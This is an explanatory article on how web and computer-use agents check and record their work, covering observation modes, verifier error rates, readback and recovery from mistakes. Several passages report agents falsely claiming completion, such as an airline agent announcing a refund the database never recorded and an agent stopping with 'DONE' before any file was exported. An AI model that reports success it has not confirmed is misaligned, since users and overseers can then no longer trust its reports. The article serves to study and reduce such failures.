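# How AI agents check and record what they do in a web browser

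## How an agent operates a browser, and what it means to verify a run

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser. It takes a goal in ordinary language ("book a table for two on Friday"), looks at a page, and then clicks, types and scrolls until it stops. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use tool are commercial examples. Some people use these agents for tasks on other people's websites, while software developers use them to test interfaces that an AI model has just written. Both groups need to know whether the agent completed the task, and its own report is poor evidence. Verifying a run means deciding from better evidence whether it succeeded.

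### The loop

An agent operates a browser by repeating a basic cycle. It observes the software, chooses an action, executes it, and uses the feedback to decide what to do next, according to *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) from Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, a company that trains such agents. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) adds two steps. The agent retrieves any stored information relevant to the current page before choosing an action, and a checker inspects the proposed action before the agent executes it, for instance to make sure that its arguments fit the tool.

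*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical browser task, marking all five unread invoice emails in a Gmail inbox as read. The agent observes the inbox, picks out an invoice, marks it, and observes the inbox again. It uses the new observation to choose its next action, and that observation is also the first evidence of whether the last action worked. Builders sometimes give up some of these observations for speed. For example, the NorthCUA software lets the model issue several actions in one response and runs them in order, so the model cannot change the plan partway through.

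In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, a run ended when the agent declared it finished, when it used up its 40 actions or its time, or when the surrounding software hit an error it could not recover from. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, most failures did not come from running out of steps. Coding agents failed 633 of 1,500 runs, and only 92 of the failed runs had reached the 50-step limit. In some of the others, the agent prepared a record but never saved it, or created a file on its own machine but never put it into the application.

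### What the agent sees and how it acts

An agent can read a page as text. Every browser keeps a tree of the page's elements, the document object model (DOM), and derives from it a smaller accessibility tree, which screen readers use. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) includes a sample from a shop's administration page with the entry "[14]: button 'Reload Data'". To press this button, an agent issues a click on element 14, and the software locates the button on the screen.

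An agent can instead work from a screenshot, finding the button in the image and clicking at its coordinates. In *SCALECUA* (2026), for example, the model gives a point on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, and the software rescales it to the real screen. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025) lists 11 actions, such as "fill this field with this value", for agents that read the interface's structure, and 18 lower-level mouse and keyboard operations for agents that see only pixels.

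Hybrid approaches are common. The NorthCUA web agents receive both the screenshot and DOM information, and can target either an element or a coordinate. Another hybrid, Set-of-Marks, numbers the clickable parts of the screenshot so that the agent can select one by its number.

How much the choice matters depends on the model and the page. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 2,910 short tasks under several arrangements. Each task was built around one interface component, such as a date picker or a filterable table. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and a screenshot, but 48.9% with only the screenshot and coordinates. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only the screenshot and coordinates, at 83.8% against 81.5%. That arrangement led by 4.5 points on uncluttered pages, but it trailed the accessibility tree by 9.7 points on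 moderately cluttered ones.

Neither method is always better, though text has done better on longer tasks. On unmodified sites, Yin and colleagues found that agents using only screenshots had pass rates 21 to 51 percentage points lower than text-reading agents built on the same models. The main advantage of screenshots is that they work with more software. *OS-MAP* (2025) uses them exclusively because accessibility trees can be bloated, inaccurate or missing in visually complex software. Text-based control also has trouble with some physical gestures. On drag-and-drop components, Guan and colleagues measured an average pass rate of 29.7% for a DOM-based toolkit and 57.4% for pixel-based control.

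This matters for verification because an agent checks its work by observing the page the same way it did while doing the work. A screenshot, the page's structure and the data on the server are each evidence of different things.

### Two jobs that look alike

In the invoice errand, the user wants five emails marked as read and doesn't care about the mail site itself. Suppose instead that a coding agent has just written a small note-taking page. It opens the page in a browser, changes a note's title, presses Save, reloads, and looks for the new title. The clicks are much the same as in the errand, but here the agent is checking whether the page works.

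An agent running an errand on someone else's site normally sees only what the site displays. A coding agent has the source code and often the database, so it can check more than the page shows. It can also wipe everything and start again, whereas an errand agent that repeats an order to make sure it went through may buy the same item twice.

A coding agent's test succeeds if the agent accurately reports what happened, while an errand agent also has to complete its task. If the title vanishes on reload and the coding agent reports the bug, the test has gone well. The run fails if the agent instead reports that the title persisted. An errand agent that correctly reports a broken Save button still hasn't done what its user asked.

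### Trajectory, completion claim, verifier

The ordered record of a run is its trajectory: what the agent observed, what it did, and what it finally reported. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write the observations and actions as

(s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

where s₀ is the opening screenshot, a₁ the first action, s₁ the screenshot after it, and n the number of steps. A simple form takes a handful of steps, and a long workflow can take hundreds.

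A completion claim is the action or message by which an agent declares its run finished. It may be a detailed message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, when the database has no record of either. It may also be a bare "done" action. Both count because in both cases the agent has stopped working and handed the task back.

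A verifier is whatever decides whether the run succeeded. Rosset and colleagues treat it as a function that takes the goal and the trajectory and returns a verdict, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. A verifier can be a few lines of code. In one task from Guan and colleagues, the agent must filter an invoices table to late payments in euros and press Apply, and a script on the page checks that the right table ended up with those filters applied. A verifier can also be a model that reads the trajectory and gives an opinion, usually called a judge, or it can be an agent. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that makes tens of tool calls for each trajectory and abstains on a requirement when the recording holds no evidence about it.

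The formal definition is a little narrow, since some verifiers don't use the trajectory. Yin and colleagues score only the backend state, which is the data on the website's server at the end of the run. If the five invoices are marked as read and nothing else has changed, the run passes, regardless of what the agent did or claimed.

### Good conduct, no result

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a particular product to a shopping cart. The agent finds the right shop and product, but the site requires a login to add the item, and the user hasn't supplied one. The agent reports this and stops.

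Did it succeed? Rosset and colleagues answer by splitting the question. The outcome is whether the user's goal was achieved, or in their wording, "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The cart is empty, so the outcome is a failure. The process is how well the agent acted given what the site allowed, and here the agent earns full marks, because it could do nothing about a login wall without credentials. (They express process as a score between 0 and 1, adding up points over the parts of the task.)

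Those marks depend on the agent's honest report. The agent would have failed on both counts if it had written "added to your cart", and passed on both if it had found another legitimate route and delivered a correct result.

Such cases are too common to ignore. When Rosset and colleagues ran their own verifier over 597 runs by a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, 63.5% passed on process and 39.9% on outcome. The verifier made these judgments, not people, but a gap of more than 20 points means that a "success rate" is close to useless unless the reader knows whether it measures process or outcome.

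A run can also fail despite a correct result. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), where agents work through software tools instead of a browser, an agent that leaves exactly the right files can still fail on process because it skipped the required reading or never checked the final state. "Process" here means following a prescribed procedure, which is stricter than acting sensibly in the circumstances.

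The user of an errand agent cares about the outcome. Developers who train agents also need to evaluate the process, because penalising an agent for being blocked by a login wall teaches it nothing useful. A coding agent stuck at the login page of its own application is more responsible for the failure, since it can usually create a test account.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Researchers measure verifiers' mistakes in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose that a judge and a human have both labelled 100 runs and, for now, that the human is always right.

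| | Human: success | Human: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Judge: failure | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge and the human give the same label to 35 + 45 = 80 runs, so their agreement is 0.80. This figure overstates how well they agree, because two raters who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. The judge labels 50% of runs "success" and the human labels 40% "success", so by chance both would choose "success" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of runs and "failure" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Chance agreement is therefore 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.

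Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The correction bites hardest when most labels fall on one side. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two groups of human reviewers agreed on 85.6% of cases, which is more than in the table above, yet their kappa was only 0.59. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.65. (This is also a warning about the assumption that the human is always right.)

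Kappa treats false positives and false negatives alike, although for most purposes the difference between them matters. The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the judge accepts, here 15 of 60, or 0.25. The false negative rate is the share of truly successful runs that it rejects, here 5 of 40, or 0.125.

Someone who relies on the judge probably wants to know what fraction of the runs it accepted are bad. This is the false discovery rate, and here it is 15 of 50, or 0.30. The false positive rate divides the same 15 runs by the number of all bad runs instead.

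The difference is small only because of the numbers in this example. If the same judge, with the same error rates, checks 100 runs by a weaker agent that succeeds just 16 times, it accepts 14 of the 16 successes and 21 of the 84 failures. Of its 35 accepted runs, 21 (60%) are failures, although its false positive rate is still 0.25. Raw agreement falls only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77, while kappa drops to about 0.42.

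The false completion rate applies the same division to the agent's own claims. It is the share of runs the agent declared finished that had in fact failed. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for 361 desktop tasks. The agent claimed success in 331 runs, and 64 of these claims were false, so the false completion rate was 19%. Only 71 runs failed in total, so 90% of the failures ended with a claim of success. A reader who sees only the 90% might conclude that the agent's claims are nearly worthless, although four in five were true. The 19% alone hides how rarely the agent admitted a failure. The rate is much higher under harder conditions: when Yin and colleagues introduced faults into websites, it ranged from 54% to 85%, depending on the agent.

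Researchers don't name error rates consistently, so the name doesn't show which denominator they used. Rosset and colleagues use "FPR" for the share of failed runs that a verifier accepts. In an appendix, they re-examine 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled as successes and reject 8 of them. They call 8/30 an FPR as well, although the denominator is now accepted runs. The "false-accept rate" in *KernelAudit* (2026), a study of programs that check AI-written graphics-chip code, is also a share of accepted items. Kumar and colleagues are trying to detect failures, so they call an alarm a "positive", and their FPR is the share of successful runs that trigger one. In the table above, that would be 5 out of 40.

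## Choosing what to check: the picture, the page or the stored data

A verifier can only catch failures that show up in the evidence it examines. In an example from the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, a web agent changes the title of record R17 to "Delivery plan v2" and clicks Save. The new title should still be there after a reload.

Saving a title with a click involves six stages: the browser sends the click to the page, the page's code runs, a request goes to the server, the server responds, the database stores the title, and the page redraws. The order varies a little, because many servers store the data before they respond and some pages redraw without waiting for a response. Any stage can fail while the others appear to work, and no single kind of evidence covers all six.

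### One click on Save

Playwright is a browser-testing tool from Microsoft that agents can also use to click. According to its *Auto-waiting* documentation, Playwright confirms before it clicks that the script's description matches exactly one element, that the element is visible, enabled and no longer moving, and that nothing else covers the point of the click. If all these checks pass, the click very probably reached the button.

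Some of the definitions are loose, though. A fully transparent element counts as visible, and a homemade button that is only styled grey counts as enabled. A script can also force a click, which skips the test for covering elements. An agent that clicks at screen coordinates doesn't get this test either, so its click lands on whatever is on top.

Next, the page's code runs. The browser console shows errors from this code, so if the Save function crashes, the console will usually contain a message even though the page looks unchanged. An empty console is weaker evidence, because the code may catch the error and discard it, or the developer may never have connected the button to any code.

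The network log shows whether a request left the browser. According to Playwright's *Request* documentation, a script can also read the data inside the request, which shows whether the page sent the new title or the old one. But a page may delay its request, and an agent that checks the log too early will miss it. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, ran three probes on a purpose-built test application in which a click scheduled work for later. In all three, the click command reported completion before the application had stored the data. The probes show that this can happen, but not how often it does on real sites.

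The log also records the server's response, but the event names can be misleading. Playwright emits "requestfinished" even when the server replies with a 404 (not found) or a 503 (service unavailable), because a reply did arrive. It emits "requestfailed" only when a request doesn't complete. A script that waits only for the request to finish would therefore count either error as a successful save. It is safer to wait for the specific response that follows the click, which Playwright supports, and then check its status code. Even a 200 (OK) doesn't prove that the save worked, because some servers put an error message in the body of a 200 response, and others send a 200 as soon as they have queued the job.

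To check separately whether the database stored the title, a coding agent can query the database, while an errand agent has to read the record again through the site. A query alone isn't enough, because the title may be correct in the database while the page still shows an old copy, which is a bug to the user.

Finally, the page redraws and may show a green "Saved" message. This is the evidence agents see most easily, but it shows very little about the earlier stages. The page's code may display the message without waiting for the server, and a hostile page can fake it.

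### Reading the page's structure

A script can examine the redrawn page without a picture. Playwright's *LocatorAssertions* documentation covers checks on an element's text, the value in a form field, the computed colour or font, and whether the element is inside the visible window. These checks are precise, but they can still give the wrong result. A check that an element contains the word "cancelled" will pass on "Your order could not be cancelled". By default the text checks also read text that the page's styling hides, so a "Saved" message that no user can see may satisfy them. The window check passes if any part of the element is inside the window, unless the tester asks for a larger share.

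The accessibility tree is better for checking the state of controls, because it records whether a checkbox is ticked, a button is disabled, or a field holds an invalid value. In Playwright, a tester can write the expected tree as a template to compare with the page. Playwright's *Snapshot testing* documentation explains that the comparison ignores whatever the template omits. A template that lists only "checkbox" passes whether or not the box is ticked. A template with one list item passes when the list has three, so a tester who uses one to confirm that a new order appears in the order list won't notice if it appears twice. A stricter setting requires the items to match exactly, but it is not the default.

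### What a picture shows and what it leaves out

Some failures exist only in the rendered page, such as overlapping panels, a long name that runs past the edge of its box, or a warning in white letters on a white background. The text is still in the page's structure and in the accessibility tree, so text checks pass. Code can detect some of these failures indirectly, for example by comparing the positions of two boxes, but the tester has to think of the right two boxes first, whereas an overlap is easy to see in a screenshot.

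Detecting flicker takes more than one screenshot. If an error panel appears for only a fifth of a second, a screenshot taken one second later won't show it, so the tester needs a video or a rapid series of frames.

A screenshot doesn't show what the server stored. It also leaves out anything off screen. According to Playwright's *PageAssertions* documentation, screenshots capture only the visible window by default, with an option to capture the full scrollable page. Even a full-page screenshot can miss rows inside a panel that has its own scroll bar. Much of a page's state isn't visible at all. For example, a form looks the same after the user's login has expired, and the problem appears only when someone presses Save.

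### Comparing two screenshots

Automated checks of appearance usually compare a new screenshot with an older one. For a layout test, the older one is a stored reference image. An agent can also compare screenshots taken just before and just after its click to see whether anything visible changed and where.

Playwright makes the comparison with two separate tolerances. One applies to each pixel. The software measures how different the two colours would look to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by default ignores differences up to 0.2. The other applies to the image as a whole, and caps the pixels that may differ, either as a number or as a share of the total. With a share r, an image W pixels wide and H pixels high passes if

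(number of differing pixels) / (W × H) ≤ r

The per-pixel tolerance is needed because browsers don't always draw the same letter identically. But it also ignores faint changes, however large the area. If every heading on the page fades slightly, the number of differing pixels may be zero.

The tolerance for the whole image can cause worse mistakes. Suppose a browser window is 1,280 by 720 pixels, and the tester allows 1% of the pixels, or 9,216, to differ. A change to the page's code then removes the Save button, a solid blue rectangle of 96 by 36 pixels, without moving anything else. At most 3,456 pixels differ, so the check still passes.

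| Area compared | Total pixels | Pixels allowed to differ at 1% | Share changed by the missing button | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, 1,280 × 4,000 | 5,120,000 | 51,200 | 0.07% | passes |
| Visible window, 1,280 × 720 | 921,600 | 9,216 | 0.38% | passes |
| The form alone, 400 × 300 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 2.88% | fails |

Two of the three comparisons pass even though the form is useless without its button. The tolerance also lets more pixels differ as the page gets longer, for no good reason. On the full page, 1% is enough to hide a full-width error banner 36 pixels high (46,080 pixels).

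Comparing the form alone fixes this case. The *Visual Regression Testing* documentation for Vitest, another testing tool, recommends comparing single components because unrelated changes elsewhere on the page cause false alarms. Comparing only the form also reduces the opposite error, missing a real change, as the table shows.

Very small changes can still go undetected. If a price goes from $100 to $700, the new digit might alter only 60 pixels, well within even the form's allowance of 1,200. A tester could lower the allowance enough to catch the digit, but then the test may start to fail because of harmless differences in how the browser draws letters. It is easier to read the price as text.

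Some parts of a page, such as a clock or a "last seen" label, change from one screenshot to the next. Testers mask these regions, which Playwright does by painting a solid pink box over each one in the screenshot. The comparison then can't detect changes under the box. If a tester masks a whole status bar to hide its clock, the comparison will also miss an error message in that bar.

A screenshot taken before the page has finished drawing won't match the reference image, so Playwright keeps taking screenshots until two in a row are identical, then compares the last one with the reference. It also hides the blinking text cursor and stops animations, skipping finite ones to their end and resetting endless ones to their starting position. These measures make the test repeatable but poor at detecting flicker. Two screenshots can also match while the server is still working, because a "Saving…"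 spinner is a still picture once its animation is frozen.

A person needs to check the reference image. On the first run there is nothing to compare with, so the tool stores whatever screenshot it takes. Playwright's *Visual comparisons* documentation tells developers to keep these images under version control and review any changes to them. If the Save button was missing on the first run and nobody checked the image, later tests will pass for as long as the button stays missing.

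### Reading the stored data back

None of this establishes that the title of record R17 is in the database. To check that, the agent needs to do a readback, which means reading the relevant state again after the action, for example by reloading the page or opening the saved record. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* example, the new title appears after Save, but the old one returns after the reload. A screenshot taken before the reload would have made the save look successful.

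The old title points to a bug in the page only if the earlier steps happened. If the agent never pressed Save, or the reload didn't complete, the old title is expected even when the page works. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* therefore asks for a diagnosis and a new test in such cases before anyone blames the product. Its bug report lists the expected and observed titles, the completed actions, the page version and the starting state. Without those details, a coding agent might try to fix a Save button that was working.

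Checking a change through the same interface used to make it can repeat the interface's mistake. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LiveUIBench*, had AI models build small personal applications and then carry out users' requests in them. For some tasks, such as changing a record's priority, the benchmark also reads the stored record independently of the interface, because an acknowledgment on the screen shows only that the interface responded. It looks up the record by its permanent identifier, so it can also distinguish an edit to the original from a new record that resembles it. Zhang and colleagues point out that reopening the application shows only that some value persisted, and that value may be wrong.

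Their results also show that a good-looking page is weak evidence of success. The best model, Grok 4.6, passed every check on opening the application in 491 of 500 tasks, but passed all the checks for the whole workflow in only 98. The strongest models most often first failed when submitting a request, which is roughly equivalent to clicking Save.

An errand agent should check its work using the route on the site that depends least on the page where it acted. After cancelling an order, for example, it might look up the order by number in the order history instead of returning to the page with the Cancel button. Reloading the page can also mislead, because some sites keep an unsaved draft in the browser and restore it even though the server never received the text. Opening the record in a fresh browser session rules this out.

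A readback can detect errors only in the fields it reads. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested a system that performs an operation on GitHub, a site for hosting code, reads certain fields back, and lets the agent continue only if they match. Across eight operations, repeated five times each, all 40 clean runs matched. The system also detected the mismatch in all 40 runs with an altered title, and blocked all 40 runs in which no readback was available. But the title was among the fields the system had a record of, so these results don't show whether it would detect damage to fields it had no record of.

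If the agent does a readback too early, a slow save looks like a failed one. One remedy is to keep checking until the save appears or a deadline passes.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), a study of agreements that specify when a service must reach a given state, compared this rule with a single check made when the agent reported. In the 56 runs without a deliberate fault, the single check was wrong once, so waiting longer made little difference there.

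A readback can also be correct at the time and wrong a moment later. Li describes a case in which an agent saves the value 10, gets no reply, saves 10 again successfully, and then saves 20. If the first request was only slow, it may arrive last and overwrite the 20 with 10. An agent that reads the value before then will see 20 and stop.

### Stopping at the export dialog

Many agents don't read anything back to check their work. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 440 desktop tasks to agents that saw only the screen and to agents that worked through prepared command-line operations. A program then checked the final files and settings. The best screen-only agent passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent passed 48.2%.

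The researchers then read 80 failed runs from each of these two agents. In the screen-only runs they found a "self-checking and verification gap", where the agent relied on what the interface displayed and declared success without confirming that the file or setting had changed. One task in Audacity, an audio editor, required adding three labels to a recording and exporting them to a text file. The agent created all three labels correctly, went through an export dialog, and stopped with "DONE", but the text file didn't exist.

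The study doesn't show how common self-checking failures are, because the researchers gave each failed run only one main label. They counted self-checking failures under whichever other problem occurred alongside them, either trouble finding the right control (38.7% of screen-only failures) or trouble carrying out the steps (61.3%).

The study lists no such gap for command-line agents, but that doesn't show that they check their work more carefully. Missing or faulty commands caused 93.8% of their failures, and an agent that has no command for a change fails before there is anything to confirm. Checking was also easier for command-line agents because the rules let them inspect files, while the screen-only agents could not open a terminal.

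One of the command-line failures shows that an agent has to read back the setting the application actually uses. The task was to change Audacity's default sample format. The agent mistook another plausible-looking setting for the right one, and the setting Audacity uses stayed unchanged. Reading back the wrong setting would not have revealed the mistake.

More detailed instructions barely helped the screen-only agent. When Zhou and colleagues spelled out the menus, dialogs and saving steps for 176 tasks, its pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. They did not test whether telling the agent to look at the result afterwards would help.

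### How much evidence a claim needs

The right check depends on the wording of the claim. Showing that "the Save button responds" takes much less evidence than showing that "the form saves". The table gives the least evidence that would reasonably establish some common claims, assuming the site is not designed to deceive the agent.

| Claim | Least evidence | What weaker evidence would miss |
|---|---|---|
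| "The Save button responds" | A visible change or a new request right after the click | A click that landed on an invisible overlay |
| "The form saves" | The same record, in a fresh session after a completed save, with every field matching what the agent entered | A "Saved" message that appears before the server answers; a draft that the browser restores |
| "The layout is fixed" | Before and after screenshots of the affected component, at each window size where it was broken, with no mask over it | Overlap and clipping, which text checks ignore; a small defect within a whole-page tolerance |
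| "The flicker is gone" | A video or rapid series of frames covering the whole action, over several attempts | Anything that happens before the page settles |
| "The price is correct" | The visible price, read as text and compared with the expected amount | A single wrong digit, which changes very few pixels |
| "The setting was changed" | The setting the application actually uses, read after closing and reopening the application | A change to a similar setting; a change that was never saved |
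| "The file was exported" | The file at the requested location, opened, with the expected contents | An export dialog that closed without writing anything |
| "The order was cancelled" | The order's status in the order history, found by order number after the cancellation request has completed | A request still waiting for approval; the cancellation of a different order |
| "The order was cancelled and refunded" | The cancelled status, plus a refund entry for the right amount | A cancelled order for which the shop keeps the money |
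| "Nothing else changed" | A comparison of all the relevant stored records before and after the run | Side effects on records that the agent never opened |

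## Checking each action, and checking again before stopping

A browser agent may take dozens of actions to finish a task, and most of them build on earlier ones. If it checks only the end result, it may discover a mistake long after making it. It can instead check each action as it goes, then check the whole task before it stops. The final check can catch problems that the earlier checks miss, because an agent that notices every missed click may still carry out the wrong plan or stop too soon.

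### Predicting what an action will do

When a click misses its button, the next screenshot usually looks the same as the last one. Many agents don't notice, and click the same spot again, sometimes until they run out of steps.

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent called VeriGUI to avoid this. Before each action, VeriGUI writes down the effect it expects. For example, before tapping "Settings", it might predict that the settings page will open. It then compares the next screenshot with the prediction. If they match, it records a success and continues. If they don't, it records "no change", looks for the cause and tries a corrected action.

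The researchers built two versions, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-VL models. They trained both in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate example responses. Recorded phone sessions contain few useful failures, so the researchers created artificial ones by showing the model the screen from before an action and telling it that the action had already happened. The correct response is to report no change and try again. These artificial failures made up 30% of the examples.

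The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes six responses to each situation, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score is

reward = action + 0.5 × effect + 0.5 × verification

The action term is +1 for the right action and −1 for a wrong one. The effect term measures how closely the prediction matches a reference description, and it counts only if the action is right. The verification term is +1 for a correct verdict on the previous action, −0.5 for reporting a failure when the action worked, and −2 for reporting a success when it didn't.

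The unequal penalties determine how sure the model should be before it reports a success. If p is the probability that the action worked, the expected verification scores are

report success: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

report no change: (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p

Reporting success scores higher only when p is above 2/3. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 1/2. Two-thirds is still quite low for an action such as paying a bill. Raising the threshold to 90% would require a penalty of −12.5 for a false success.

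To test the training, the researchers again paired unchanged screens with histories that listed an action as done. They counted how often the model repeated the failed action and how often it chose a correct one instead.

| Smaller model | Repeated the failed action | Chose a correct recovery action |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Trained on successes only | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| First stage, with artificial failures | 26.5% | 45.5% |
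| Both stages | 24.3% | 51.1% |

Training on successes alone made recovery worse, presumably because the model learned that actions always work. Most of the improvement came from adding failures to the first stage. In the second stage, rewarding only the action gave a recovery rate of 44.9%. Adding the verification reward raised it to 48.1%, and adding the effect reward raised it to 51.1%. These figures don't show how much of the small gain from the verification reward came from the unequal penalties.

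Noticing a failure is also easier than fixing it. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in only 11.0% of cases, but chose a correct recovery action in just 21.9%.

VeriGUI also did better than its base models on live tasks. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks in a real browser, the larger version succeeded 59.7% of the time, against 47.0% for its base model. On AndroidWorld, which uses real phone applications, the rate rose from 14.9% to 25.1%. Some of this gain may come from ordinary practice on phone tasks. The checks also take time, and the smaller version needed about 26% longer per task than its base model.

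Both the training and the recovery test assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. This lets the researchers use the old screen as the result of any wrong action, so they don't need a live phone. It also covers a common problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of phone agents in which repeated ineffective actions accounted for 72.3% of failures. But the assumption excludes clicks that open the wrong page, pages that load halfway, and applications that crash.

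It also excludes a failure specific to the web, in which the page falsely displays "Saved" as the agent predicted, but the server stored nothing. An action can also work without changing anything visible, and an agent that treats every unchanged screen as a failure may then submit the same order twice. The live results suggest that the habit of checking carries over to messier settings, but they don't show how often VeriGUI detects these failures.

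### Screenshots that are out of date

Comparing the screen with a prediction works only if the screenshot shows the page at the right moment. An agent can take the screenshot before the page has finished updating, or act on it after the page has changed again.

Waiting helps with the first problem. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a desktop agent that waits a second and looks again before repeating an action that had no visible effect. If the same action has no effect twice, the agent must switch methods, for example from clicking a menu to using a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes up three times, it must change its whole approach.

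A fixed wait, such as one second, may be too short for a slow server and needlessly long for a fast page. Waiting for the expected result until a deadline is usually better, but if the deadline passes, the agent still can't tell whether the action is slow or has failed. It should do a readback before repeating any action with consequences. Waiting also doesn't help when the page shows a success message for an action that failed.

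The second problem is that the screen can change while the model is choosing an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. On average, 6.51 seconds passed between the screenshot and the resulting action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. If a list reloads or a dialog opens in that time, a click at fixed coordinates lands on whatever is now there. Waiting longer before taking the screenshot doesn't fix this, because the delay comes afterwards.

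A second check just before the click can catch changes that occur after the model sees the page. Xu's software takes a new screenshot, compares it with the one the model saw, checks whether the open windows have changed, and blocks the click if it finds a difference. This adds less than a tenth of a second. In 180 trials in which a window appeared before the click, the software blocked every click, and it raised no false alarms. But it caught almost none of the changes that left the screenshot identical, such as a transparent layer over the page. Playwright's test for covering elements, described in the previous section, is better suited to detecting such a layer. Neither check would detect that someone else had bought the last ticket if the page still showed it as available.

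### Mistakes that surface many steps later

Checking each action shows whether it did what the agent intended, but the intention may be wrong. If an agent is supposed to add up this year's invoices but opens last year's list instead, the total will be wrong even though every click did what the agent predicted.

Such mistakes are common in long tasks. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six agents long tasks, many spanning several applications, and traced 619 failed runs to the step where each went wrong. Only 19.1% of the failures began with an execution error, such as a misplaced click. Planning and perception errors caused 57.3%, and errors in deciding when to stop caused 23.5%. A check like VeriGUI's mainly addresses execution errors. Their 19.1% share is far below the 72.3% of phone failures that came from repeated ineffective actions, probably because the agents and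 tasks were so different.

The first clear sign of a mistake also came late, a median of 17 steps after the mistake itself. In 60% of the runs where a sign appeared, it appeared only at the last step. In one run, the user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The agents in this study could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by then Kimi-K3 could no longer see the original mistake.

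Hu and colleagues then tested whether agents could recover from their own mistakes. They restored each failed run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and let the agent continue, without telling it that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed errors most often, but recognised only 44.0% of them even from its best restart point. GPT 5.5 recovered most often, completing 25.5% of the tasks within three attempts from its best restart point. An agent's success on fresh tasks was a poor guide to how well it handled its own mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors.

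Recognising the error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent recognised it succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the others. Agents often identified the problem but left the damaged data as it was, or repaired only part of it.

A delay of a few steps clearly makes an agent less likely to recover from a mistake. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, ran a similar test with 1,216 cases and shorter delays. All 12 agents did worse when they took over five steps after the mistake rather than one. Qwen3-VL-Plus, for example, fell from 46.1% to 33.5%. The evidence on longer delays is mixed. In CUA-Recovery, GPT 5.5 completed 20.1% of tasks when it took over immediately, 25.5% after 20 steps and 18.9% after 25. These figures aren't directly comparable, because fewer of the failed runs could be used to test late takeovers.

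One reason for the early decline may be that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of coding, terminal and scientific tasks, though none in a browser. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. (Some of that may simply reflect difficult stretches of a task.)

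Feedback from the environment greatly affected whether agents recovered from mistakes. Coding agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the software they were working on exposed the problem. Terminal agents were more likely to notice a mistake but fail to recover from it. An agent running an errand on someone else's website probably gets less useful feedback than a coding agent testing its own application, so it has more reason to look for evidence itself.

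The original mistake is hard to find afterwards. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in each run, and the best result was 32.3% on terminal tasks and 26.8% on coding tasks. Checking a value just before reusing it is probably easier. An agent about to copy an invoice total into a payment form can reopen the invoice and confirm the year, customer and amount. This adds one check at the point where a mistake would spread, and the agent doesn't have to re-examine all the earlier steps.

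Training can also help agents handle failure, mainly when it shows them failures, as with VeriGUI. After Hu and colleagues trained a model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, it noticed 35.2% of its own errors, up from 19.9%. The same amount of training on runs without mistakes raised the share only to 23.6%.

Too many examples of errors in training do harm, however. Bu and colleagues got the best results when 10% of the training steps involved reflecting on an error, but at 30% the agent did worse than with none. VeriGUI's smaller version also chose the right action less often when half of its first-stage training examples were failures. An agent that keeps doubting correct work wastes steps and may undo that work.

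### Knowing when to stop

An agent can stop before the task is finished, or finish the task and keep going, and the extra actions can undo the result. In one small informal test, an agent logged in to a website, saw the "Logout" link and correctly concluded that the login had worked. It then clicked the link, and its final report cited the "Login" link, which had just reappeared, as evidence of success.

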